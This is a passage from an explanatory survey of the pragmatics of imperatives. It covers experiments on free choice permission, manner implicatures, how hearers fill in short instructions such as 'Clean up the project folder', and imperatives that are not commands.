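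Participants rejected the free choice sentence about as often as they rejected plainly false ones, but drew the ordinary implicatures only a third to a half of the time. Marty and colleagues ruled out the explanation that "permitted" simply prompts more inferences than "not required", because the plain sentence with "permitted" had the lowest rate of all. They favour a mixed theory in which free choice is part of the meaning of the permission, and its counterpart with "not required" is an implicature. This fits the earlier data in Chemla (2009), which found one family of implicature theories incomplete, mainly because of free choice.

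Tieu and colleagues then compared positive and negated sentences directly. In their experiments a puppet guessed what a character could buy, and participants rewarded it with a small, medium or large strawberry, depending on how right the guess was. In the critical trials Angie could buy only the boat, and the puppet guessed either "Angie is allowed to buy the boat or the car" or the same sentence with "not". If free choice is an implicature, the positive guess is true but misleading and should get a medium strawberry, while the negated guess is false and should get a small one. On Goldstein's account the presupposition fails for both guesses, so they should get the same reward.

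In the first experiment, with 120 people, both guesses mostly earned medium strawberries, as Goldstein's account allows. Ordinary "or" sentences such as "Angie will buy the boat or the car", judged when she bought both, showed the difference that an implicature should produce. But participants were generous even to false guesses. When Nina could buy only the peach and the puppet guessed that she could buy the peach *and* the carrot, over 85% of the rewards were medium. A second experiment had the same flaw.

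In the third experiment, Tieu and colleagues trained people not to reward half-right guesses and excluded those who kept doing it, which left 117 of 182. These participants mostly gave small strawberries to both the positive and the negated free choice guess. They still distinguished "Angie is allowed to buy the boat" from its negation when she *had* to buy it. This experiment provides the best evidence of the four, although its result depends on excluding over a third of the sample. The fourth experiment, which compared "any" with "some", showed the same pattern more weakly (p = .055).

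Tieu and colleagues don't think this refutes the implicature account. Its defenders could adopt a proposal by Émile Enguehard and Emmanuel Chemla, on which the implicature arises under "not" more easily for free choice than for plain "or". After denying that Angie may buy the boat or the car, a speaker can add "She's only allowed to buy the boat!" without much strain, whereas "Angie didn't buy the boat or the car. She bought both!" needs special emphasis. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* still reports no consensus on a single treatment.

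Participants in these studies judged descriptions of rules that somebody else had made. A person who describes a rule can say, "Angie is allowed to buy the boat or the car. I don't remember which." A host who offers cake or fruit can't easily add "I don't remember which," because her own words give the permission. Kamp's original theory dealt with permissions like hers, which take effect when spoken. Marty and colleagues didn't test his theory, because a proper test would compare sentences about permission with sentences about other kinds of possibility, and their experiments covered only what was permitted or required.

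## What unusual wording in a request implies

Besides comparing a command with a stronger one that the speaker could have given, the hearer can compare it with a shorter one that asks for the same thing. "Stop the car" and "Make the car stop" both require the driver to bring the car to a standstill, but a driver whose passenger says the second may wonder whether she thinks the brakes have failed.

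Grice's maxim of Manner tells speakers to be brief. In his example, a reviewer who could have written that Miss X sang "Home Sweet Home" writes instead that she "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score". Readers conclude that she was barely singing. Later linguists turned this kind of example into a general rule.

### Horn's two principles

The American linguist Laurence Horn thought that most of Grice's maxims came down to a conflict between two kinds of economy. In *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, Horn sets Quality aside as more basic than the others and reduces the rest to two principles:

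- Q: make your contribution sufficient, and say as much as you can, given R.
- R: make your contribution necessary, and say no more than you must, given Q.

Horn's Q principle serves the hearer, who needs enough information in a clear form, while his R principle serves the speaker, who wants to save effort. Horn took this opposition from George Kingsley Zipf, who studied word frequencies. Zipf noted that a language would need only a single word, covering all meanings, if only the speaker's effort mattered, and would have a separate word for each meaning if only the hearer's did.

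The principles support opposite inferences. Under Q, the hearer assumes the speaker didn't mean what she left out, as when "some" suggests "not all". Under R, he assumes she left it out because it was too obvious to mention, so he supplies it. The flatmate who brings home the usual kind of milk is relying on R. When the two conflict, Stephen Levinson, whose own theory is close to Horn's, gives priority to Q. Krifka (2006), in *Die Neo-Grice'sche Betrachtungweise von Horn und Levinson*, explains that Levinson does this because Q inferences depend on fixed sets of alternative words, while R inferences depend only on a general preference for typical cases.

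When two expressions could describe the same thing, Horn expects the principles to give them different uses. The shorter or more familiar one comes to stand for the typical case, and the longer one for cases in which the shorter one wouldn't have been appropriate. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests that he did it indirectly. One of Horn's examples could be a customer's request, "I'd like to see something in pale red." The shop assistant shouldn't fetch anything pink, because a customer who wanted pink would have asked for it.

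Levinson accepted this pattern but objected to deriving half of it from Q. "Some" and "all" differ in how much information they give, whereas "killed" and "caused to die" differ in how much effort they take. So he used three rules of thumb, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* quotes:

- Q: "What isn't said, isn't."
- I: "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified."
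- M, for manner: "What's said in an abnormal way isn't normal."

Horn admits the objection raises a real question, but he keeps two principles because in both cases the hearer reasons from the words the speaker chose not to use.

### Stopping a car

Levinson also specifies what the longer expression conveys. In Krifka's version of the account, both expressions cover a range of cases, B, and the plain expression would bring to mind the typical part of that range, b. A speaker who uses the marked, or less usual, expression implicates that she means the part of B outside b. Krifka illustrates this with two German statements that amount to "Hans stopped the car" and "Hans brought the car to a standstill".

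For a command, B can be all the ways in which the hearer could comply, and b the usual way. The driver can then reason as follows:

1. She has told me to make the car stop.
2. "Stop the car" would have required the same result in fewer words.
3. If she had said that, I would have taken her to mean the usual method, which is to press the brake pedal.
4. Nothing suggests that she is opting out, so I go on presuming that she is cooperating and had a reason for the longer form.
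5. If she didn't have the usual method in mind, that would explain it, and nothing else I can think of does.
6. She can expect me to see this, and she has done nothing to stop me thinking it.
7. So she has implicated that I should stop the car in some other way.

He might pull the handbrake or run the car up a grassy bank. But the last line is stronger than the argument justifies. As with the eggs and the boxes, he needs another premise, here that she cares which method he uses. She may only be telling him not to rely on the brake pedal, and if he tries it and it works, he has hardly disobeyed her.

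The second line is also questionable. Rett (2020), in *Manner implicatures and how to spot them*, doubts that "kill" and "cause to die" are synonyms, because in every context the first seems to mean direct killing and the second indirect killing. If so, the indirectness may be part of the meaning of "cause to die". "Make the car stop" may have a similar problem, since "make" can suggest overcoming resistance. In that case, the passenger would have stated part of what the driver thinks he inferred.

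Rett's best examples avoid this problem. "Jane is as tall as Bill" and "Jane is as short as Bill" both give the two people the same height (taking "as" to mean an exact match), but only the second suggests that they are short. "Short" doesn't always carry that suggestion, because "Jane is shorter than Bill" can be true of two tall people. Similarly, a carpenter who says "Cut a plank as short as this one" is asking for the same cut as one who says "Cut a plank as long as this one", and the unusual wording adds only that the sample counts as short.

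### How manner implicatures behave

Rett checks manner implicatures against the usual tests for conversational implicature. She uses statements, but most of her results carry over to commands.

Hearers can work out these implicatures, which concern the marked phrase in particular. "As short as Bill" suggests something only about height, and "Make the car stop" suggests an unusual way of stopping the car, not an unusual car. Speakers can also reinforce the implicatures by stating them outright without sounding redundant. Rett's example is "Jane caused the sheriff to die, which is to say, she killed him indirectly." A passenger can likewise say, "Make the car stop, and don't use the brakes."

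Implicatures that come from unusual wording are hard to cancel. Rett finds it odd to say, with no earlier conversation, "Jane caused the sheriff to die, although she murdered him outright." The same words are acceptable as an answer to "Did she somehow cause the sheriff to die?", because the person asking had already chosen the phrase. Rett concludes that marked phrases carry no implicature when the speaker has "a conversational excuse for choosing them". If a driver asks, "Shall I make the car stop?" and the passenger replies, "Yes, make the car stop," the driver can brake as usual, because the passenger is only repeating the driver's words.

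Manner implicatures also arise inside longer sentences. "The judge believes that Jane caused the sheriff to die" can mean either that the judge thinks the killing was indirect or that the speaker thinks so, while the judge believes it was plain murder. Relayed orders are ambiguous in the same way. If someone says, "She wants you to make the car stop," the driver can't tell from the words whether the passenger or the messenger chose the longer phrase. If the messenger rewords the order as "She wants you to stop the car," the implicature is lost. Grice recognized that rewording usually preserves an implicature but may not when the implicature depends on how something is said.

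A prohibition reverses the order of strength on a scale such as "some" and "all", but it has less effect on manner implicatures. "Don't make the car stop" is still longer than "Don't stop the car", so the hearer still has a reason to ask why the speaker chose the longer wording. Rett finds that "No student is as short as her professor" likewise still implies that the professors are short.

### Paraphrase, detail and repetition

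Simple examples show that unusual wording can signal several different things. Horn says that speakers who choose a longer form always have "a sufficient reason, but it is not always the same reason". Psychologists have tested people with instructions that include more description than necessary, and other researchers have tested language models with marked phrasing.

Odd wording may imply something other than an unusual task. Rett discusses Grice's case of parents who spell out a word so that their children won't understand it. If one of them says, "Can you get the I-C-E C-R-E-A-M?", the other should quietly fetch ordinary ice cream. Rett also describes wording that is vaguer than the occasion calls for, which implies that the speaker doesn't want to commit herself. A manager who says "I'd be happier if those files weren't here on Monday" may mean "Shred the files" and want to be able to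 deny it later. If so, her assistant might sensibly ask for the order in writing.

Needless detail can signal a contrast. "Fetch a chair for my father's wife" suggests that the woman isn't the speaker's mother, since "my mother" would have been shorter. But detail can also be only a precaution. Horn notes that "bone the chicken" already means taking the bones out, yet people say "debone the chicken" to make the same request, in case someone wonders whether to put bones in. He illustrates the worry with Amelia Bedelia, the housekeeper in a series of children's books, who reads "dust the furniture" and sprinkles powder on it.

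Repetition often calls for more of something. Krifka's example is a man who "slept and slept", which suggests an unusually long sleep, and a recipe that says "stir and stir" presumably wants more stirring than usual. But in Afrikaans, repeating *skop* ("kick") as *skop-skop* means to kick tentatively. English also has a pattern that runs against the division of labour. Someone who asks for "a SALAD salad", with the stress on the first word, wants the most typical kind, with lettuce and no tuna. Horn reports that when someone called "Is there a doctor in the house?" at a 1987 lecture for linguists and other academics, about a hundred hands went up, and the caller replied, "No, I need a DOCTOR doctor." In these cases the longer form asks for the ordinary thing because the shorter one covers too much.

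### Other reasons for a long request

The fifth line of the driver's argument assumes that nothing else explains the longer form. In practice, something else often does.

Unusual wording may be a sign of politeness. According to a paper in the *TLS19 Conference Proceedings*, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson held that orders and requests threaten the hearer's "negative face", roughly the wish to be left to do as one likes, so speakers soften them. Extra words are more likely to be polite when they surround the description of the action, as in "Do you think you could possibly stop the car?", than when they are part of it, as in "Make the car stop". This clue isn't reliable, since people also soften a request by describing the action vaguely.

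The speaker may also have different habits, since a phrase is marked only by comparison with what is usual among the people who use it. Zipf reported that in the northern United States "potatoes" meant the ordinary white kind, while southerners used it for sweet potatoes and called the white ones "Irish potatoes". A northern shopper asked by a southerner for Irish potatoes might have hunted for something special when any white potatoes would do. Usage can also change within one household. When Horn's colleague Ellen Prince was having a house built, "the house" in her messages first meant the one she lived in and later the new one, so the address meant by "Deliver it to the house" would have depended on the month.

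A third possibility is that the speaker didn't know the shorter form. A visitor who has forgotten the word "kettle" may ask her host to heat water in "the metal thing with the handle", and the host shouldn't look for an unusual pot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that second-language learners need more than grammar and literal meaning to become fully proficient. A learner may know both "pink" and "pale red" without knowing that calling something "pale red" implies that it isn't pink.

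Finally, the speaker may have copied the wording. A clerk might paste "Kindly cause the attached document to be printed" from an office form into an email and mean only "Print this". Rett's point about excuses explains why the phrase then carries no implicature. In her examples, though, both people have heard the earlier conversation, while the recipient of the email may not know that the clerk copied the phrase.

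### How much a long form should count

Under the theory, the hearer must rule out these explanations, but the theory doesn't specify how likely each one is. An invented example shows how much these likelihoods matter. Suppose a terse speaker and a wordy speaker each make 1,000 requests, 100 of which ask for something unusual. The terse speaker uses a long form for 60% of the unusual requests and 5% of the ordinary ones. The wordy speaker also uses it for 60% of the unusual requests, but for 50% of the ordinary ones.

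| Invented figures | Terse speaker | Wordy speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Long forms among 100 unusual requests | 60 | 60 |
| Long forms among 900 ordinary requests | 45 | 450 |
| Chance that a long request is unusual | 60/105 = 57% | 60/510 = 12% |
| Chance that a short request is unusual | 40/895 = 4% | 40/490 = 8% |

A long form from the terse speaker raises the chance of an unusual request from 10% to 57%. A long form from the wordy speaker barely raises that chance, although she uses long forms for unusual requests just as often. If 2% of requests were unusual, only about 20% of the terse speaker's long forms would be unusual requests. A hearer who reasons from the words alone would treat all these cases alike. He can't do better with a stranger's first request, because he doesn't know how she usually talks.

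Rett reviews several models that use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. These models assume that a marked form takes the speaker more effort. That could in principle explain the difference between the two speakers, but the hearer would need to know how much effort the longer form takes this speaker, and a clerk with a template can produce it with no extra effort. Rett describes two of the recent models as "quite empirically abstract".

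What the hearer should do depends on the harm a misreading would cause, so the figures don't determine that either. The driver can try the brake at once, since that complies with the passenger's words on either reading. An assistant who isn't sure whether "I'd be happier if those files weren't here on Monday" is an order to shred them should ask first.

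## How a hearer fills in a short instruction

Most instructions are short and plainly worded, and hearers have difficulty with them because the words leave so much out. Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, imagined a customer who orders a hamburger and gets one encased in solid plastic. The waiter has brought a hamburger, but the customer would hardly agree that the waiter had done what he asked.

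*The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes two later examples of Searle's. A customer who orders steak and fried potatoes takes for granted that nobody will deliver them to his house, set the steak in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. If I tell you to cut the grass and you stab it with a knife, or to cut the cake and you drive a lawnmower over it, you haven't obeyed me. Searle thought "cut" has the same meaning in both orders, and that we rely on what we know about how people cut grass and how they cut cakes to understand each one.

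The hamburger encased in plastic is the better example because it is clearly still a hamburger. Stabbing a lawn barely cuts any grass, so the ordinary meaning of "cut" may be enough to explain that failure.

Recanati identifies three features of these background assumptions. First, they are unlimited in number. Second, changing them changes what counts as obeying. Where gardeners cut grass into strips to sell as instant lawns, someone told to cut the grass may be right to use a knife. Third, a speaker can't state them all, because each added phrase brings assumptions of its own. A customer who adds "on a plate" still assumes that the plate will be clean.

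Boisvert and Ludwig's formula for obedience doesn't remove the difficulty, because whether the block of plastic makes "You will bring me a hamburger" true is just as unclear as whether it satisfies the order.

Jerrold Katz, another philosopher of language, thought that a speaker could always put her full meaning into words. His principle of effability holds that every language has a sentence that fully expresses any given thought, and that people rely on context mainly to save words. For example, a speaker can say "Thank God, he's gone" instead of describing the man who has just asked a stupid question about mind and body and left the room. Sperber and Wilson answer that the longer description needs context too, since it could fit many men. Adding exact times and coordinates might not help either, because the speaker need not be thinking of the man in those terms. Katz's view is still partly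 true of written instructions. A writer can spell out any one detail that worries her, such as the full path of a computer folder, but the reader will still have to fill in others.

### Cleaning up a folder

Suppose the head of a small team writes to a colleague on Monday, "Clean up the project folder before the demo." Both know that on Thursday she will open the team's shared folder on a large screen in front of a client. The folder contains the slides for the client, a budget, forty old drafts and some photographs from an office party. Relevance theorists divide the work of understanding her into several tasks. The colleague does them together, but they are easier to describe one at a time.

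Several of her words have more than one sense. A folder can be cardboard, "demo" can mean a street protest, and to clean up can mean to win a lot of money. Sperber and Wilson apply their least-effort rule to choices like these, using the example "The child left the straw in the glass." People think of a drinking straw rather than a cereal stalk, because a child drinking through a straw is a familiar scene that they remember as a unit. Showing a client some files is an equally familiar scene at work, so the colleague may never notice the other senses. If her next message is "There's coffee all over it", he will revise his reading and look for a cardboard folder.

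He also has to work out which folder and which demo she means. Because her imperative has no subject, he must also work out who is supposed to act. This is easy if she wrote only to him, but if she wrote to three people, each may assume she meant one of the others.

Some expressions have no definite meaning until the hearer fills a gap in them. Linguists call filling this gap saturation. *Rethinking explicit utterance content*, a paper on how hearers understand assertions, gives examples from the relevance theorist Robyn Carston. "He is too young" leaves open what he is too young for, and "Sally's portrait" leaves open whether she painted it, owns it or sat for it. "Project folder" has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify how the folder is connected with the project. "Clean" may have one too, since a folder can be clean enough for colleagues but not for a client.

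Hearers also add content that no word or grammatical slot calls for, which is known as free enrichment. Sperber and Wilson compare "I have had breakfast" with "I have been to Tibet". Taken literally, each sentence means only that the event happened at some time in the past. An adult has obviously had breakfast at some point in her life, so the hearer takes the speaker to mean that she has had it recently enough not to need food. A trip to Tibet can be worth mentioning whenever it took place. The hearer enriches "before the demo" in the same way as the breakfast remark. If the colleague tidied the folder on Monday and let it fill up again by Thursday, he would literally have cleaned it up before the demo. He infers that it should still be tidy when she opens it and that the team shouldn't lose anything it needs.

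Finally, he may adjust a word's meaning for the occasion, which gives what relevance theorists call an ad hoc concept. The adjusted meaning can be narrower or broader than the dictionary sense. In Carston's examples, "Boris is a man" may mean that Boris is a typical or an ideal man, which is narrower, and "Let's get rid of the empty bottles" will usually include bottles with a few drops left in them, which is broader. The colleague can do both with "clean up". He narrows it to moving the drafts and photographs out of sight, which excludes wiping the folder, and broadens it by counting the folder as clean even if the subfolders the client won't see are still a mess.

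By now he understands roughly that she is telling him to make the part of their shared folder that the client will see presentable for Thursday, without losing anything they need. Sperber and Wilson define an explicature as a communicated assumption that develops the incomplete meaning the speaker's words encode. His interpretation is an explicature, although he supplied most of the detail himself. If he also gathers that she is nervous about the client, that is an implicature, because he reaches it by reasoning from the instruction and what he knows about her.

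### Where the hearer stops

A hearer who follows the relevance-theoretic procedure stops interpreting once he is satisfied. For an instruction, that presumably means once he knows what to do and why the speaker is asking. The colleague's reading gives him both and explains why she mentioned the demo, so he doesn't consider whether she wanted all the files in the same format.

In a different context the hearer would stop at a different interpretation. Sperber and Wilson show this with the sentence "Peter's bat is too grey." After "Your team is disqualified from the baseball game", the hearer understands that Peter's baseball bat breaks the rules. After "We have chosen John's mouse for our breeding experiment", he thinks of an animal that is unsuitable for the experiment. If no client will see the project folder, its disk is nearly full, and the demo needs space for a large video, then "Clean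 up the project folder before the demo" means deleting big files. Moving the drafts to another folder on the same disk would not help, and the party photographs matter only if they are large.

A hearer can misread an instruction when he and the speaker have different contexts in mind. If he saw a warning about the disk that morning and she didn't, deletion may be the first interpretation he thinks of. It explains her message, so by the procedure he stops there, with no sign that anything is wrong. He would do better to notice that deleting drafts is hard to undo and that copying them to another disk first would suit her in either case, but that means thinking about the consequences of a mistake rather than about what she meant.

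### Disobeying or being unhelpful

Go back to the client, and suppose that the colleague deletes all forty drafts. The folder looks spotless on Thursday. On Friday his manager needs two of the drafts, and he protests that he did what she said. Whether he did depends on where the content he should have filled in belongs, and theorists disagree about that:

| Theorist | Where "without losing anything we need" belongs | What the colleague has done |
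|---|---|---|
| Carston | In the explicature | Not what she told him to do |
| Recanati | In what she said | Not what she said |
| Kent Bach | In the "impliciture", which is implicit in what she said | What she strictly said, but not what she ordered |
| Jason Stanley | In what she said if a hidden slot in the sentence calls for it, and otherwise in an implicature | Depends on the grammar of "clean up" |
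| Grice | In an implicature | What she said, unhelpfully |

Recanati's view is close to Carston's. He argues that someone who orders a steak is speaking completely literally and isn't hinting that it should come without concrete, even though what satisfies the order depends on things the customer left unsaid. He therefore rejects the idea that this unsaid content is indirect. An implicature is indirect, as when "There is the door" conveys an order to leave.

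Bach tries to keep both intuitions. According to *Rethinking explicit utterance content*, he accepts a notion of what is said close to Grice's but denies that this is what a speaker asserts. The speaker asserts the impliciture, the filled-out version. If we extend this view to commands, the colleague can correctly say "I did what you said", but he has still disobeyed, because she ordered the filled-out version. People make the same distinction when a child tidies a bedroom by pushing everything under the bed.

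Stanley argues that wherever context affects what a speaker literally says, it does so by filling a slot in the sentence, even if the slot is not pronounced. His evidence is that what fills the slot can vary with another phrase. In "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains", the rain falls wherever John is each time, so Stanley concludes that the sentence contains a hidden variable for the place. Similarly, in the instruction "Whenever you finish with a folder, delete the drafts", the drafts to be deleted change with the folder. Critics reply that this test finds slots too easily. "Everywhere I go, two and two make four" makes sense, but it is implausible that "two and two make four" contains a hidden variable for places.

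Hidden variables can account for which drafts the speaker means, but they help much less with the hamburger. If a waiter could spoil an order in endless ways, the sentence would need a slot for each one, or a single slot so general that it no longer constrains anything. Stanley can avoid this by treating the absence of plastic as an implicature. But then a waiter who serves the hamburger encased in plastic has carried out the order to the letter, and most people would find that as hard to accept from Stanley as from Grice.

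One way to test whether content is part of a sentence's meaning or only an implicature is to put the sentence inside a longer one. L. Jonathan Cohen used this test against Grice in 1971. In his example, Tom may be content if the old king has died and a republic has been declared, but not if a republic has been declared and the old king has died. The two conditions differ only in the order of events, which Grice treated as an implicature of "and". Cohen argued that if the order were only an implicature, the two conditions would be the same and Tom's attitude would make no sense.

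The same test works for the folder. Suppose the manager adds, "If you can't clean it up in time, ring me." The colleague could delete everything in a minute, but sorting it would take him until Friday, which is too late. He ought to ring her, so "clean it up" in the if-clause must mean the filled-in task of sorting the folder.

This is good evidence that the filled-in content matters to the condition, but weaker evidence that it is an explicature. Rett found that manner implicatures can arise inside longer sentences, so passing the test doesn't rule out an implicature. *Rethinking explicit utterance content* points out that Cohen's example shows only that three claims can't all be true: that "and" means no more than it does in logic, that conventional meaning alone fixes a sentence's truth conditions once the references are clear, and that "if" operates on those truth conditions. Someone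 could give up the first and say that "and" sometimes means "and then".

The paper goes further and questions whether hearers need to build a filled-out version of the sentence. On its view, to interpret an assertion is to grasp what the speaker is now committed to. Theorists find it natural to spell out those commitments in a longer sentence, but the hearer needn't do so. What a speaker asserts, as opposed to implies, is whatever she could have uttered instead with broadly the same commitments. The paper discusses only assertions, but the idea suits commands rather well. The colleague may simply know which files to move and which to keep. "Move the drafts and photographs somewhere the client won't see them" would have bound him in much the same way as the original instruction, so it is part of what she told him to do. "I don't want to look disorganised on Thursday" would not, since he could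 act on it without moving any files. The paper acknowledges that an exact substitute rarely exists, so hard cases remain unresolved.

### What depends on the boundary

None of the five accounts denies that the manager meant him to keep the drafts she needs, so they agree about what a good colleague would do. They differ over what she can blame him for and what he can do on her authority. Suppose he moves the drafts to an archive and another member of the team complains that her drafts are missing. If moving them was part of the instruction, he can answer, "The manager told me to." If it was an implicature, he can say only that he thought the manager would want it.

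Sperber and Wilson hold that a speaker can be just as responsible for what she implies as for what she states, so the boundary matters less than this suggests. When Peter asks Mary whether she would drive a Mercedes and she says she wouldn't drive *any* expensive car, she is fully committed to the implication that a Mercedes is expensive. She has also encouraged him to think that she wouldn't drive a Rolls-Royce. If he decides that she wouldn't drive an Alfa Romeo either, he takes more of the risk himself. The colleague's conclusions can be ranked in the same way. The party photographs clearly have to go. Moving the budget too is a guess, and if she then can't find it in front of the client, much of the fault is his. On this view, someone who ignores a very obvious implicature may deserve as much blame as someone who ignores an explicature.

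### How much a hearer may add

Stanley objected that free enrichment, in which hearers add whatever the context makes relevant, would allow readings that nobody gets. "Everyone likes Sally" can't be used to say that everyone likes Sally and her mother, even when the context makes it clear that they like both. He asked what stops hearers from adding the mother in such cases.

The same question arises about the folder. Suppose the manager's inbox will also be on the screen on Thursday, it is full of embarrassing messages, and the colleague has access to it. He might well tidy it, and she might be grateful. But she hasn't told him to clean up the inbox, so he doesn't disobey her by leaving it alone. Sperber and Wilson's definition of an explicature doesn't exclude reading her instruction as covering both the folder and the inbox. It requires only that the explicature develop what the words encode,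 and an instruction to clean up both contains the instruction to clean up the folder.

Relevance theorists can reply that if the manager had also wanted the inbox done, she would have made that easy to recognise by typing three more words, "and the inbox". This is sensible, but the same reasoning would imply that she didn't want the drafts kept, because she also left out the three words "keep the drafts". She left that instruction out because she expected the hearer to think of it. If the state of the inbox is obvious enough, she could expect him to think of that too.

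A better reply is that free enrichment works locally, on the meanings of particular words and phrases. Moving files instead of deleting them is one way of cleaning up, so the colleague can reach that reading by narrowing the verb. In Carston's example "Mary gave John a pen and he wrote down her address", hearers similarly narrow "wrote" to writing with the pen. But cleaning up the inbox isn't a way of cleaning up a folder. To conclude that he should do that, he would have to consider why she gave the instruction and what else would serve her purpose, which is how people work out implicatures. The same goes for Sally's mother.

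The local rule sorts these cases correctly, but broadening makes it less secure. If "empty bottles" can include nearly empty bottles, "project folder" might include an inbox where half the project's files arrive as attachments. A defender of the rule can answer that a nearly empty bottle is taken out with the empty ones, while tidying someone's inbox is a different job from tidying a shared folder. That seems right, but it is a judgement of degree, and it raises the wider dispute about whether the principle of relevance is definite enough to rule anything out.

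Narrowing is the safer of the two adjustments for the colleague. Whatever he does under the narrower reading still fits her words, and if he moves the drafts when she wanted them deleted, he can delete them once she complains. If he stretches the instruction to cover her inbox and deletes a message she needed, nothing in her words allowed it.

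## Imperatives that are not commands

The colleague knew that the manager who wrote "Clean up the project folder before the demo" wanted him to do it. But he couldn't have learned this from the grammar alone, because people also use imperatives when they aren't giving instructions. They use them to comfort the sick ("Get well soon"), to plead for dry weather ("Please don't rain") and to complain when someone steps on their foot ("Step on me, why don't you!").

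### What the speaker wants and what she is trying to get done

An ordinary order like "Leave!" describes the hearer leaving, conveys that the speaker wants him to leave, and urges him to do so. Condoravdi and Lauer (2012), in *Imperatives: meaning and illocutionary force*, point out that the desire and the urging can each be missing, and sort imperatives into four groups on that basis.

| Group | Examples | Does the speaker want it? | Is she pushing the hearer to do it? |
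|---|---|---|---|
| Directives | "Hand me the salt, please"; "Don't touch the hot plate!" | Yes | Yes |
| Wishes | "Get well soon!"; "Drop dead!"; "Please, don't rain!" | Yes | No |
| Permissions and invitations | "Okay, go out and play"; "Have a cookie" | She doesn't mind it | Only if he already wants to |
| Disinterested advice | A stranger's "Take the train that leaves from over there" | Apparently not | No, he already has the goal |

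An imperative that expresses a wish doesn't need a hearer who can help, or any hearer at all. Someone on the way to a blind date may think "Be blond!" The outcome may even be settled already, as in Kaufmann's example "Please don't have broken another vase!"

Permissions given with an imperative are narrower than those given with "allow". Kaufmann notes that a speaker can say, a little stiffly, that she hereby allows you to leave through the back door and hereby allows you to leave through the front, but she can't say "OK, leave through the back door, and OK, leave through the front door." A speaker who uses the imperative seems to assume that the hearer has already formed a preference and will now act on it.

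Some imperatives fall outside the four groups. A German speaker can stress "you" and add the particle *mal* to say "*You* try touching a hot stove" as a dare. The speaker means that the hearer should have that experience before he talks about it, and isn't asking him to touch the stove.

Kaufmann has a good argument against a claim a Gricean might make, that an imperative always means an order and hearers infer its other uses, much as they infer that "Can you pass me the salt?" is a request. When a speaker does one thing by doing another, a report can mention both, so a parent can say that he denied his son's request for chocolate *by ordering* him to finish his pasta. But nobody would say that a passer-by advised a stranger to take the A-train by ordering him to take it. The passer-by advises without ordering, so the basic meaning of an imperative has to be weak enough to cover both orders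 and advice.

### Desirable, but to whom?

Wilson and Sperber proposed a weak meaning of this kind in *Mood and the analysis of non-declarative sentences* (2012, first published in 1988). Jary (1998) explains in *Is Relevance Theory Asocial?* that, on their account, an imperative describes a state of affairs as potential and desirable. "Potential" means compatible with everything the speaker assumes about the actual world, which is why "Turn into an earwig" is normally unacceptable. The imperative does not specify who finds the state of affairs desirable, so the hearer works that out from the context and considerations of relevance.

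If what an imperative describes is desirable to the speaker, she is giving an order, making a plea or expressing a wish. If it is desirable to the hearer, she is giving advice or permission. It can also be desirable to both. When a visitor knocks, he shows that he would like to enter, and "Come in" tells him that the person inside would like it too. This explains the groups in the table without giving each a separate meaning.

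Jary uses the same account to explain when an imperative is rude. A speaker who uses an imperative to convey what *she* wants presumes that her wants are relevant to you. That is reasonable from a boss, a close friend or someone asking for forgiveness, but presumptuous from a stranger who wants your seat. A maxim for commands seemed to need a separate condition about the speaker's standing, but in Jary's account that condition follows from the presumption of relevance.

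The account has more trouble explaining what imperatives can't do. Jary and Kissine, in *Mood and the Analysis of Imperative Sentences*, object that it doesn't explain why nobody can use an imperative to *claim* that something is potential and desirable, or why "Win the lottery" sounds strange when said to a friend who has bought a ticket. Winning is potential and he would like it, so on this account the sentence should work as a good wish, as "Get well soon" does. Instead he will think he is being told to make sure he wins.

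### From understanding an order to carrying it out

Jary and Kissine trace both problems to relevance theory's picture of the mind, in which the conclusions a hearer draws from an utterance are only further beliefs. He may come to believe that the speaker wants the door open and will be annoyed if it stays shut, but these beliefs are not yet an intention to open it.

They therefore add a second kind of mental representation, the action representation, which can cause its owner to move. Two people can share a belief but not an action representation. If you and an exact copy of you are standing in front of a closed door, you can both believe that it is closed, but your intention to open it is fulfilled only if you open it, and your copy's only if she does. An action representation doesn't have to include who is to act, since that is always its owner, and it can concern only what its owner regards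 as neither settled nor impossible.

According to Jary and Kissine, the imperative is the sentence form designed to produce representations of this kind. That would explain why it usually has no subject, and why it can't be used for assertions, which exist to spread a belief among several people. When someone says "Open the door, John," only John can respond with an intention that matches the words, which Jary and Kissine call *consuming* the utterance. Everyone else in the room just forms the belief that the speaker is telling John to open the door. Jary and Kissine think Wilson and Sperber were broadly right about these bystanders.

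Their account explains several of the odd cases by the lack of a consumer. Rain clouds can't understand "Please don't rain." A child sent to apologise to a neighbour may mutter "Please be out" on the way without intending the neighbour to hear. An advertisement that reads "Be the envy of all your friends" isn't addressed to anyone in particular. A recipe isn't either, but someone cooking from it wants directions and so turns "Add salt and stir" into a plan of his own.

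"Get well soon" is a harder case, because the speaker does intend the patient to hear and understand it. Jary and Kissine admit that good wishes may be a counterexample, but set them aside as marginal because English speakers can't freely invent new ones and languages differ in how far they allow them. Greek, for example, doesn't use imperatives for wishes at all. This is defensible, although "Have a nice day" is a common sentence.

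Jary and Kissine also have to revise the notion of relevance, because an action representation can't serve as a premise for drawing conclusions. They suggest that the gain lies in the benefits the hearer can foresee from acting.

A defender of Wilson and Sperber could answer that "I want you to open the door" also gets people to open doors, and a hearer responds to that sentence by forming a belief about what the speaker wants. So people must already have some way of forming intentions from their beliefs and goals, and imperatives may simply use it.

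This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why a hearer can deny the truth of "I want you to open the door" and not of "Open the door".

### Committing oneself to a preference

Condoravdi and Lauer look at the speaker instead of the hearer. They noticed that even a disinterested adviser can't advise someone to do something while saying she doesn't want them to do it. If someone asks her how to get into a building, she can reply, "Officially, you are not allowed to, but just go through this door," but it would be odd for her to reply, "I don't want you to, but just go through this door."

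Imperatives also allow less contradiction than statements about desires do. A person can say that she wants rain tomorrow because it would cancel a picnic, and also that she wants it to stay dry so that she can go hiking. But if she says, "Please rain tomorrow so the picnic gets cancelled! Please don't rain tomorrow so I can go hiking!", she sounds as if she keeps changing her mind. Someone can also answer "I want you to give me an aspirin" with "You're lying, you don't," but the same answer to "Give me an aspirin!" makes no sense.

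Their explanation uses the idea of an effective preference. People have desires, duties and habits that pull in different directions, but to act they have to combine them into one consistent ranking. A ranking is consistent if, whenever some of the preferences in it can't all be fulfilled together, at least one of them ranks below another. The rule for imperatives is then:

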